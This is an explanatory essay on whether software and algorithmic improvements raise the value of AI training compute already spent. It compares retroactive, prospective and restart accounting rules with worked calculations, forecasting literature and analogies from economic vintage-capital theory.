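# Do algorithmic improvements raise the value of AI training compute already spent?

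## Training compute, software efficiency and effective compute

Effective compute is a measure of progress in artificial intelligence. Forecasters calculate it by multiplying the amount of computation used to train a model by the efficiency of the methods that turn this computation into capability. Researchers have used this measure since at least 2020, but it does not specify how a new method affects the value of computation that a developer has already spent.

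A lab might spend 100 days training a model and, on the last day, find a method that halves the compute needed to reach any given level of performance. Training that used to take 100 days would now take 50 on the same machines. One could count the finished model as 200 days of training with the old method, because each day of compute can now achieve twice as much. Or one could still count it as 100 days and note only that the next run will need less compute to reach the same performance.

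The second entry seems sensible, since the discovery does not change the finished model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes roughly the same distinction between better training algorithms, which are used in the next training runs, and more efficient inference (running a finished model for its users), which lowers costs immediately. But laboratories do not always start from scratch. If this one can build on its finished model with the new method, some of the old 100 days may gain value, though how much is an empirical question. The discovery might even reduce the finished model's commercial value, because a competitor who learns the method can match the model in 50 days.

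### The basic terms

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts as the model works through data. These adjustments require arithmetic, mostly floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, whereas hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at that speed.

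Developers usually train a model in two stages: pretraining, which is general training on a large body of data, and post-training, which shapes the model for use. For years, most language models received about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development. That changed around September 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Their developers found that extra post-training compute improved the models substantially. Even before then, post-training had a large effect relative to the compute it used. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

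A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how a model's error falls as the training grows. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from a widely used one:

L = L₀ + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text; N is the number of parameters; D is the amount of training data, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words); and L₀ is the error that no amount of training removes. Researchers estimate the remaining constants from the runs. Training compute is approximately C = 6ND, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Because N and D are in the denominators and have fixed exponents, halving the removable error requires multiplying compute by the same factor whatever the starting point. Researchers therefore compare training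 runs by ratios and plot them on logarithmic scales.

Algorithmic progress is the improvement in what a given amount of compute achieves. Anson Ho and colleagues call one algorithm twice as good as another if it reaches the same benchmark result with half the compute. The term is slightly misleading, since Ho argues in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that better training data may account for most of the gain. Ho uses "software progress" to cover both algorithms and data, and "software efficiency" also covers both here.

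### From software efficiency to effective compute

Software efficiency, S, is how many times less compute today's methods need than the methods of a reference date to reach the same level of capability, such as a certain loss. If training a model from scratch to that level takes F₀ FLOP with the old methods and F₁ FLOP with today's, then S = F₀/F₁. On the reference date, S equals 1.

Effective compute follows in one step. A laboratory trains a new model with C FLOP and today's methods, and the model reaches some level of capability. Today's methods needed C to get there, so the old methods would have needed S × C. That number is the model's effective compute:

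E = S × C

If the laboratory in the opening case trains its next model for another 100 days with the new method, that model has an effective compute of 200 days under the old method. The derivation applies here because the laboratory used the new method throughout that model's training, so it does not cover the model the laboratory had already finished.

A developer can use the same improvement to reach the same capability for less money or a higher capability on the same budget, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the improvement in both ways. On a chart of capability against the logarithm of training compute, a better method shifts the whole line to the left. The single number S fully describes this shift only if the new line is parallel to the old one, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that some of the most important gains depend on the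 scale of training and on the choice of reference point.

For the same reason, effective compute has no absolute unit. Heim and Koessler stress that it is relative to a performance metric as well as a reference model, as in "four times the effective compute of GPT-4, by test loss", and that researchers have not agreed on which metric to use or when in a model's lifecycle to apply it. E will be larger if measured after post-training than before, although post-training may have used little compute.

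How fast S rises is uncertain. Ho's best guess in 2026, including post-training, was about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. At tenfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability halves about every 110 days. If the best guess is right, a laboratory should therefore expect it to nearly halve during a 100-day run.

### The calculation for 2012 to 2018

Hernandez and Brown (2020), two researchers at OpenAI, made an early and influential use of the product in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their fixed level of capability was the performance of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. On the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, their AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1 percent of the time. They then trained later networks from scratch and counted the FLOP each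 used to reach the same accuracy.

By 2018 the network ShuffleNet needed 25 times less compute to train than AlexNet. It required 4.5 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took 5.5 times fewer operations. In 2019 EfficientNet needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which corresponds to a doubling of efficiency every 16 months.

For the other factor Hernandez and Brown turned to an earlier analysis by Amodei and Hernandez, who had found that the compute of the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Since that series stopped in 2018, they paired it with the efficiency gain up to 2018:

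300,000 × 25 = 7,500,000

Effective compute for the largest experiments had thus risen about 7.5 million times in six years. They explained the figure by asking how much compute a developer would need to scale up the models of 2012 to match those of 2018, with more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

Hernandez and Brown called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest, with reason. The factor of 25 comes from modest image classifiers, while the factor of 300,000 describes very large training runs, such as the one for AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. They thought 25 was probably too low for such systems. They had found a 61-fold gain in machine translation over three years, and their method could not measure the gain from reaching a capability for the first time, when there is no earlier system to compare against.

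Both factors compare one training run with another. The 7.5 million figure compares a 2018 run using 2018 methods with a 2012 run. AlexNet's accuracy stayed at 79.1 percent over that period. The calculation does not show that the FLOP spent in 2012 had become 25 times more valuable by 2018, although a reader who sees only the 7.5 million could easily think so.

### Three quantities under one name

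In this literature, "compute" can mean the FLOP in one training run, the total FLOP across all runs, or the chips that developers have installed. These three quantities grow at different rates, and the size of E depends on which one C stands for.

Scaling laws take the compute of a single training run as their input, and this is also the quantity that Hernandez and Brown multiplied. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, in the version of November 5, 2026, estimates that it has grown 5-fold a year for frontier language models since 2020 (90 percent interval: 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months. This trend describes the largest runs, and individual products depart from it. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model.

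The sum over all runs is much larger. Besides the final run that produces a released model, a developer pays for experiments, synthetic data (training material that other models generate) and models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For two Chinese developers over roughly the following year, they estimate 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher.

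It is also debatable which FLOP belong to a given model. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI asked whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a large model that wrote its training data, but left the question open. A similar problem arises when a developer builds a new release on an older base model. Denain and Wu count the base only once when both versions appear, which is right for a company's total but doesn't determine how much training compute to attribute to the newer model.

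Installed chips are a capacity, measured in FLOP per second or in equivalents of a standard chip, the Nvidia H100. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the world's stock roughly tripled during that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). An entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from November 18, 2026 reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The trends page gives a figure of 2.5-fold a year for growth in the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which are additions to the stock. Companies use only part of the stock for training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025, and that about half of it was used for inference in 2025.

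The installed chips limit c(t), the rate at which developers spend training compute. C(t) is the total spent up to a given date. A laboratory whose stock of chips stops growing still adds to C every day, but recent compute makes up a smaller share of the total. If spending has grown 5-fold a year for a long time, four fifths of all the FLOP ever spent date from the last twelve months, compared with only a tenth if spending has been flat for ten years.

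### Why the date of spending matters

Forecasting models often work with growth rates, which turns the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency into a sum. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete as proportional to the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Such an equation has no term for when the compute was spent. If compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency grows 3.5-fold (about the paper's estimate), effective compute grows 17.5-fold a year.

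Effective compute is the product of software efficiency, S, and training compute, C, and it does not account for when the compute was spent. This doesn't matter for a sequence of new models, each trained from scratch with current methods, but it does when C is a running total. Suppose two laboratories have each spent 100 units of compute on a single model, and software efficiency has just risen from 1 to 2. The first laboratory spent all its compute before the improvement, and the second spent all of it afterwards. S is now 2 and C is 100 for both, so the formula gives each laboratory 200 units of effective compute. But by the comparison that defines S, the second laboratory's model matches 200 units of training with the old methods, while the first laboratory's model matches 100.

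A forecaster who tracks compute over time therefore needs a rule for compute already spent. The retroactive rule uses the product as it stands, which gives the first laboratory 200 units. The prospective rule values each FLOP at the efficiency on the day the laboratory spent it, which gives 100. Under the restart rule, those 100 units contribute nothing to the laboratory's next model, which starts from zero with the better method.

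## Three ways to value training compute after a software improvement

Laboratories rarely stop training to wait for better methods, so a rule for valuing past compute has to work when compute use and software are changing at the same time. All three rules can be written in terms of S(t), the software efficiency on day t; c(t), the rate of compute use; and C(t), the total compute used so far. The formulas and worked numbers below are original calculations from these definitions unless a source is named.

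### The retroactive rule

The retroactive rule multiplies everything spent so far by today's software efficiency:

E(t) = S(t) × C(t)

If S doubles overnight, so does E, even if every training chip was idle that night.

This is the right value for what all the compute spent so far would produce if a developer could spend it again today. A laboratory that worries about competitors might want to know this value, because a rival with the same budget and today's methods could train a model that good. The rule also fits any improvement that a developer can apply directly to a finished model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a research note on how fast AI could improve its own software, lists better prompting and better tool use as examples.

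Forecasters have used the product for years. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast converted expected algorithmic progress into an equivalent increase in training compute, and two later models calculated their compute requirements the same way. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from an organisation that evaluates AI models, set the effective compute of the best AI equal to C(t)S(t). METR calls C "compute", so one could read it as the budget for a new model instead of a running total. On either reading, a rise in S improves the best AI immediately, without a new training run.

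The product may be appealing partly because better software does raise the value of chips already installed, since a chip runs whatever code its owner loads. But multiplying the chips' speed by software efficiency gives S·c, the rate at which a developer can add effective compute from now on. This rate does not measure the value of the operations those chips performed last year.

### The prospective rule

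Under the prospective rule, each FLOP enters the total at the efficiency of the day on which the developer spent it, and keeps that value:

E(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) × c(u) du

A laboratory that spends 10 units when S is 1 and another 10 when S is 3 has 10 + 30 = 40 units of effective compute. The retroactive rule would give it 60.

This rule naturally fits a model that its developer never stops training, where E measures what the model has absorbed. Forethought applies it to a scenario in which a developer has trained an AI with 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days, then uses half of the same chips to search for better algorithms and half to train the AI further. After 60 days, each new training FLOP adds four times as much as it did at the start. But the total has risen only from 10²⁹ to 1.6 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP because, as Forethought puts it, it is "hard to make a big difference to the 100 days initially spent".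 By then the developer has spent 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP on training. The retroactive rule would multiply all of it by four, giving 5.2 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP, more than three times Forethought's total.

### The restart rule

If a developer starts a new model on day a and trains it from scratch with the methods of that day, its effective compute is

E(t) = S(a) × [C(t) − C(a)]

This calculation excludes all compute spent before day a. It also holds S at its starting value, so an improvement that researchers find during the run doesn't count until the next run.

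The restart rule gives what a new model will have. It suits a new method that cannot use the old weights, such as a different architecture. It also matches how Hernandez and Brown measured software efficiency, by comparing complete training runs from scratch. Forethought mentions that the researcher Ege Erdil has built a version of its scenario in which every new model is trained from scratch.

The restart rule probably undervalues old models, because developers can still use them to train new ones. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the language model BERT with about 3 percent of the training compute. DistilBERT looks like a thirtyfold gain in software efficiency if only its own training is counted, but that gain depended on first training BERT. Epoch AI adds that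 distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but does not by itself produce higher ones. So some of the compute that the restart rule writes off may show up instead as a rise in S.

### The term S′·C

The retroactive and prospective rules look quite different as totals. Their rates of change differ by a single term. Writing S′ for the rate at which software efficiency is rising, the product rule of calculus gives

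retroactive: E′ = S·c + S′·C

prospective: E′ = S·c

Both rules contain the term S·c, today's spending at today's efficiency. They differ only in that the retroactive rule adds S′·C, which revalues everything spent before.

Revaluing past compute can easily add more effective compute than new training does. Suppose a laboratory has used 1,000 units of compute and now uses 2 units a day, while S stands at 1 and rises by half a percent a day, or about sixfold a year. New training then adds 2 units of effective compute a day and the revaluation adds 5, so under the retroactive rule most of the laboratory's progress would come from compute it has already used.

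Another way to see the difference is to express old compute in terms of today's FLOP, by dividing E by S. Under the retroactive rule the result is just C, and a FLOP never loses value. Under the prospective rule, the quantity X = E/S changes at the rate

X′ = c − (S′/S)·X

which is the equation for a stock that grows with new spending and depreciates at the rate of software progress. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, a FLOP from twelve months ago is worth a tenth of a FLOP today. The old compute has lost nothing in absolute terms, but a developer can now replace it for a tenth of the price. The restart rule writes off the entire stock on the first day of the new run.

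Economists had the same argument about machinery. In the standard method of growth accounting, which Robert Solow introduced in 1957, better technology raises the productivity of all equipment, whatever its age. Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001), in *Accounting for Growth*, quote Solow's own objection to this three years later: it assumes that "old and new capital equipment participate equally in technical change", whereas many innovations need new equipment before they can have any effect. Solow's alternative model lets the capital stock k grow according to

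dk/dt = i·q − δk

where i is investment, q is the state of technology for making new equipment, and δ is the rate at which equipment wears out. If one replaces i with c and q with S, and sets δ to zero because a model's weights do not wear out, the equation becomes the prospective rule. Greenwood and Jovanovic draw the consequence that technology of this kind brings no gain without new investment. A 1966 paper by Solow and three co-authors, which Diewert (2008), in *The Aggregation of Capital over Vintages*, quotes at length, puts the rule in words: improvements "apply only to new vintage capital, not to investments made in the past".

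The analogy is imperfect because, in the model Diewert studies, a firm uses a machine unchanged until it scraps it, while a laboratory can keep training an old AI model.

Nor does one have to choose between the two extremes. Harper (2003), in *Technology and the Theory of Vintage Aggregation*, describes how the economist Robert Hall combined them in 1968, with one factor for technology that reaches all equipment and another for technology built into equipment of a particular year. For training compute, one can split software efficiency in the same way, S = S₁ × S₂, where S₁ covers improvements that reach existing models and S₂ covers those that help only new training. Then

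E(t) = S₁(t) × ∫₀ᵗ S₂(u) × c(u) du

This becomes the retroactive rule if all progress is of the kind in S₁, and the prospective rule if all of it is of the kind in S₂. Determining how progress divides between the two kinds requires evidence about particular methods.

### A single large improvement

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model for 100 days at a constant rate. If one day of training with the original method counts as one unit, the model has received 100 units of training. Researchers then find a method that makes training k times more efficient.

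Under the retroactive rule the model is worth 100k units immediately. Under the prospective rule it is still worth 100, but each further day of training now adds k units. After d more days it has 100 + kd, so it reaches 100k when

d = 100(k − 1)/k

A model trained from scratch with the new method has kd units after d days. It matches the old model's 100 units after 100/k days and reaches 100k units after 100 days.

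| Gain in efficiency, k | Retroactive value at once | Days of continued training to reach that value | Days for a restart to regain the old level | Days for a restart to reach the retroactive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 110 | 9 | 91 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 99 | 1 | 100 |

After a 10 percent gain, the laboratory needs only nine more days of training to reach the value that the retroactive rule assigns immediately, and discarding the old model would waste most of the original run. After a hundredfold gain, the laboratory has to repeat nearly the whole run to reach the value assigned by that rule.

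Large improvements make old compute nearly worthless because the laboratory can replace it quickly. The new method can match the old model's 100 units in 100/k days of training, so keeping the model saves only that much time. The saving is 50 days at k = 2 and 10 days at k = 10, and a manager might well give up 10 days for a cleaner start or a better architecture. Under the retroactive rule, by contrast, larger improvements add more value to the old run.

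If the laboratory goes on training the old model, both totals keep growing, and the retroactive total stays 100(k − 1) units above the prospective one. This gap shrinks relative to the totals. For k = 10, the retroactive total is ten times the prospective total on the day of the discovery. After 100 more days, the totals are 2,000 and 1,100 units, and 900 days after the discovery, they are 10,000 and 9,100.

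### Steady growth

Real software progress involves many improvements, and compute spending has grown along with it. Suppose that both have grown exponentially for a long time, S at the rate g_S and c at the rate g_c. These are continuous rates, so fivefold growth a year corresponds to g = ln 5, or about 1.61. The integrals are then simple:

total compute: C = c/g_c

retroactive: E = S·c/g_c

prospective: E = S·c/(g_S + g_c)

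Dividing the retroactive value by the prospective value gives

1 + g_S/g_c

This ratio is constant. If software efficiency and spending both grow fivefold a year, the retroactive value is twice the prospective one, and both grow 25-fold a year. The gap is modest because the two values differ most for old compute, and spending grows so fast that four fifths of the total compute is less than a year old. At a combined growth of 25-fold a year, a factor of two amounts to about eleven weeks of progress.

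Other plausible growth rates do not change the result much. If spending still grows fivefold a year, Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold yearly growth in software efficiency gives a ratio of 2.4, and the ends of its interval, twofold and fiftyfold, give 1.4 and 3.4. METR assumes that software efficiency was rising fivefold a year in January 2026 and that compute grows 2.6-fold a year, which gives a ratio of 2.7.

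The restart rule fits the same pattern. A laboratory that puts all its compute into successive 100-day runs, with software and spending both growing fivefold a year, ends each run with 46 percent of the prospective value and 23 percent of the retroactive value. Those shares are the same for every run, so effective compute grows 25-fold a year under this rule as well. (A different length of run would change the shares but not the growth rate.)

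As a result, past trends cannot easily show which rule is correct. A forecaster who sees effective compute and capabilities rise together will get the same slope from any of the rules. The constant factor only changes the number that links effective compute to capability. In METR's model, this number is E_hac, the effective compute at which an AI could automate half of the tasks in AI research and development. The automated share depends only on the ratio of C·S to E_hac. If a forecaster divides effective compute by 2.7 throughout and chooses E_hac to match the same share of automation in 2026, E_hac also falls by a factor of 2.7, and the predictions are identical as long as growth is steady.

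This result has a precedent in the dispute about machinery. Harper reports that Dale Jorgenson observed in 1966 that Solow's two models were indistinguishable if growth was exponential. Hall's analysis helps explain why. The value of an old machine might depend on today's date, the year it was built and its age, but any two of these determine the third. With exponential growth, a forecaster can describe the same compute as rising in value with every discovery or as staying fixed while new compute improves, and the two descriptions will differ only by a constant.

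### When the rules come apart

The constant ratio depends on steady growth, so forecasts for a period in which growth changes are where the choice of rule matters.

Suppose software and spending have both grown fivefold a year, and then spending levels off while software keeps improving at the same pace. The retroactive value starts at twice the prospective value, and rises to 2.9 times after one year, 4.3 times after two and 9 times after five. In the first year after the change, effective compute grows 13-fold by the retroactive rule and 9-fold by the prospective rule, down from 25-fold under both. Both growth rates then fall towards the fivefold pace of software, but the ratio between the totals keeps rising. This is because C equals a growing number of years of spending, and the retroactive rule keeps raising the value of all the old compute in it.

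Even a slowdown in compute growth would change the ratio. METR assumes that compute growth falls to twofold a year by 2030 and then gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058. If software kept improving fivefold a year and compute spending grew at either rate for long enough, the ratio would settle at 3.3 with twofold growth or 8.2 with 1.25-fold growth. A constant that a forecaster fitted in 2026 would no longer account for the ratio.

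In the extreme case, a laboratory halts training but its researchers keep working. The laboratory's effective compute stops growing on the day of the halt under the prospective rule, but keeps rising fivefold a year under the retroactive rule, even though its models have not changed.

Faster software progress also widens the gap between the rules. If spending keeps growing fivefold a year while software progress accelerates from fivefold to a hundredfold a year, the ratio rises from 2 towards 3.9, with most of the increase in the first six months. A single tenfold breakthrough immediately raises the ratio from 2 to 20, but the ratio falls to 2.4 after six months as new compute far outweighs the old. Forethought's scenario has both a fixed stock of chips and accelerating software, which is why the two rules already differed by a factor of more than three after 60 days.

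All these examples take the pace of software improvement as given. If that pace depends on effective compute, because AI systems do the research, the choice of rule also affects how fast S rises. A similar complication arises in economic growth models. Berger (2001), in *Putty-Putty, Two-Sector, Vintage Capital Growth Models*, notes that when technology improves at a given rate, models with and without Solow's embodied progress have the same long-run growth but approach it at different speeds. Berger then makes technology depend on research. In one version, whether old equipment shares in new technology affects the best division of labour between research and production, and with it long-run growth. In another version, long-run growth is the same in both cases.

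### What the prospective rule assumes

The prospective rule gives old compute no credit for new discoveries, but it assumes that a developer can switch to a new method in the middle of a run without losing anything. In the 100-day example with k = 10, the old model has as much effective compute as a new model would have after 10 days. The formula treats the two models as equivalent from then on, which assumes that the old model would learn from the new method as quickly as the new one. How quickly it would learn depends on the method, and changing the training data is very different from changing the architecture.

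The prospective total can also overstate what a small, old model has gained from a long period of further training. Continuing a run adds data, but the number of parameters, N, stays the same unless the developer finds a way to enlarge the model. In the scaling law of Ho and colleagues, the part of the error that comes from N then does not shrink. A new run with the same compute could reduce that part by using a larger model.

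A small loss from switching matters most when the improvement is large. Suppose the new method is 15 percent less effective on the old weights than on a fresh model. After d days the old model has 100 + 0.85kd units and the restarted model has kd, so the restart overtakes it when d = 100/(0.15k). That takes 333 days for a doubling in efficiency (k = 2), more than three times the length of the original run, but only 67 days for a tenfold improvement (k = 10).

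## Which improvements reach a model that is already trained

Some improvements change only the code that runs a model's weights or the text that goes into the model, so a developer can apply them to an old model as soon as they appear. A better optimizer or a cleaner pretraining dataset affects training, so by default it helps only later models. In the split S = S₁ × S₂, prompts and the code that runs the model belong in S₁, and optimizers belong in S₂. Fine-tuning is harder to place because it needs new training, but usually not much.

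### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Prompting means changing the text a model receives, for example by adding a few solved problems or asking for step-by-step reasoning. A tool might be a calculator or a web browser that the model can call. A scaffold is a program around the model that splits a task into steps, passes results from one call to the next and may compare several attempts. None of these methods requires changing the weights, though developers sometimes fine-tune a model to use a tool.

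Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured such gains in terms of training compute. For a model trained with C FLOP, they looked up its benchmark score with an enhancement, then estimated C′, the compute that the same kind of model would need to reach that score without it. They called the ratio C′/C the compute-equivalent gain. They ran no experiments of their own, and the published results they used often gave only a lower limit on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20.

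Most of the enhancements studied had a gain above 5. Each typically required a one-time use of less than 1 percent of the original training compute, but some greatly increased the compute needed to run the model.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (multiple of the original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one benchmark, lower on others | none | 5 to 50 |
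| Prompt for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | over 10 on a coding benchmark | none | 80 |
| Verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | 1 |

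A gain of 9 from a better prompt fits the retroactive rule for a single model, at least on the benchmarks where the prompt helps. The rule fits past compute in general less well. Davidson and colleagues note that extra training compute tends to help across many tasks, whereas an enhancement often helps in only one domain, and that many enhancements work only once a model is large enough. A prompt for step-by-step reasoning may add nothing to a small model from years earlier, so applying one factor S₁ to all past compute would overstate what such models gain.

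Part of the gain from a compute-heavy scaffold comes from using more compute on each answer, which is not a software improvement. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that larger token budgets raise frontier models' scores substantially, but by amounts that differ sharply between benchmarks. Newer generations of models improved on older ones mainly by solving more tasks, and solving them more reliably, and less by using tokens efficiently. A larger token budget alone therefore probably won't make an old model perform as well as a new one.

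It is difficult to separate the effect of a better scaffold from the effect of extra inference. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compares several scaffolds around Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the model and its reasoning-effort setting unchanged. On the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, ranking the scaffolds by average score gave the same order as ranking them by average cost in every configuration. Extra inference is therefore a plausible cause of the gains, but the higher costs could also be a result of them, since an agent that reaches more levels has more chances to use tokens.

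New models can also improve old ones by writing scaffolds for them. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), various AI models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, which itself stayed fixed. On one platform, scaffolds from stronger models raised its score by 0.31, compared with 0.17 for scaffolds it built itself. This is close to a pure case of the retroactive rule, since progress elsewhere improved a finished model. But the best scaffolds exploited regularities in the benchmark and had ordinary code do part of the solving, so gains of this size may not carry over to other work. Redwood Research, in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), judged that scaffolding had so far brought "extremely minimal gains" on general-purpose software engineering.

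A developer who wants a scaffold's benefit without the cost of running it can train a model to imitate the scaffolded system. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports that models of the same size performed worse than the system they imitated, while larger models, longer reasoning or a simpler scaffold narrowed or closed the gap. Some of the gain therefore stays outside the weights, in a scaffold that the developer can move to another model but has to keep paying to run.

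### Cheaper and faster inference

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model takes less memory and the chips move less data for every token. Forethought counts it among the improvements that apply instantly. It doesn't make the model more capable and may make it slightly less accurate, so effective compute in the strict sense stays the same or falls slightly. But the model can do more work on the same budget. If a laboratory halves its running costs, it can run twice as many copies of each model, or run each copy for twice as long, without spending more. Old models benefit immediately, as under the retroactive rule, but a forecaster should count the gain as more AI labour rather than more capable AI.

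These gains are also limited. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, points out that quantization cannot go below one bit per weight and that a chip cannot be busy more than 100 percent of the time. Quantization can therefore shrink a model with 16-bit weights at most sixteenfold. The post cites an estimate that inference efficiency at a fixed level of quality improves about threefold a year, and proposes that the main cause is the distillation of ever better large models into small ones. If that is right, most of the fall in prices comes from replacing old models rather than running them more cheaply.

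### Reasoning training on an old base

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Developers make reasoning models by training a pretrained model this way.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from reasoning training in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then found where it reached the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, o1's likely predecessor GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match it. The reasoning training most likely added less than 20 percent to the compute. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they found a roughly tenfold gain, with a range from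 1 to 100 times, assuming the model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, which let Epoch AI separate the gain from training from the gain from extra thinking. The two contributed about equally, so a tenfold total gain would mean a factor of roughly 3 from each. Extended thinking used 10 to 20 times as many output tokens. The gain also depends on the task. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning models did little better at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Reasoning training works best on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks, so the average gain on real work could be lower.

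The prospective rule can't easily account for a gain like o1's. Suppose the base has 100 units of training, the reasoning training adds 20, and the result performs like a model with 900. Under the prospective rule, the 20 new units would have to be worth 800, or 40 each. But the same 20 units would achieve very little on a model with random weights, because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reinforce. It is more accurate to apply the retroactive rule and say that the new training multiplied the value of the base, with the qualification that this took a small amount of new compute.

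That description fits the first round of reasoning training, which took little compute, better than the later ones. Redwood Research attributes most of the improvement from o1 to its successor o3 to more reinforcement learning, for which OpenAI used ten times as much compute, and guesses that this amount was similar to what GPT-4 had needed for pretraining. Once a developer has the method, each further gain from it requires additional compute, used at the current efficiency, as under the prospective rule. Epoch AI expected this phase to arrive quickly because post-training compute was growing so fast that tripling it would soon be like tripling all training compute.

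### Why OpenAI did not simply upgrade GPT-4.5

Developers may never apply an improvement to an old base model, even when they could. In early 2025 OpenAI had working reasoning methods and a very large new model, GPT-4.5. In Epoch AI's round-number illustration of what such methods were worth, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. Under the retroactive rule, GPT-4.5's $200 million of pretraining should have become about as valuable as $2 billion had been before. Yet OpenAI chose a smaller model as the base for GPT-5.

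According to Epoch AI, the obstacle was the effort needed to get the new methods working at that scale. During reinforcement learning a model attempts many tasks, which takes more time and compute if the model is large. OpenAI would have needed to run more experiments and perhaps to get more high-quality post-training data. It was also under commercial pressure, because Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster". Redwood Research guessed that OpenAI's reinforcement learning on GPT-4.5 had not been very effective, because of the model's size.

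OpenAI's largest pretraining run therefore probably gained little from the most important new method of its time. The retroactive rule gives the value a developer could get from old compute after enough experiments, but for large models those experiments can take so long that a smaller or newer base model is the better choice.

### Architectures, optimizers and pretraining data

An optimizer is the procedure that uses a model's errors to change its weights, so a better optimizer doesn't help a finished model until training resumes. The same is true of better pretraining data. Redwood Research lists the improvements that help with pretraining loss: architecture, training settings such as the learning rate, the ratio of data to parameters, the optimizer, more efficient training code and the mix of data. None of these helps a model that has stopped training. If the developer resumes training,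 a new optimizer or dataset raises the value of each FLOP used from then on, which is the prospective rule.

A new architecture raises a further problem, because it determines what each weight does. If the new design cannot use the old weights, the developer has to start again, as the restart rule assumes. But developers can often change only part of the architecture, and recent work has converted the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. *Attention Editing* (2026) describes one procedure. The developer copies every weight that still fits, gives the new attention parts random weights, and trains the edited model to imitate the original until the new parts work. The new parts start with random weights because converting the old attention weights directly becomes restrictive when the new design differs a lot from the old.

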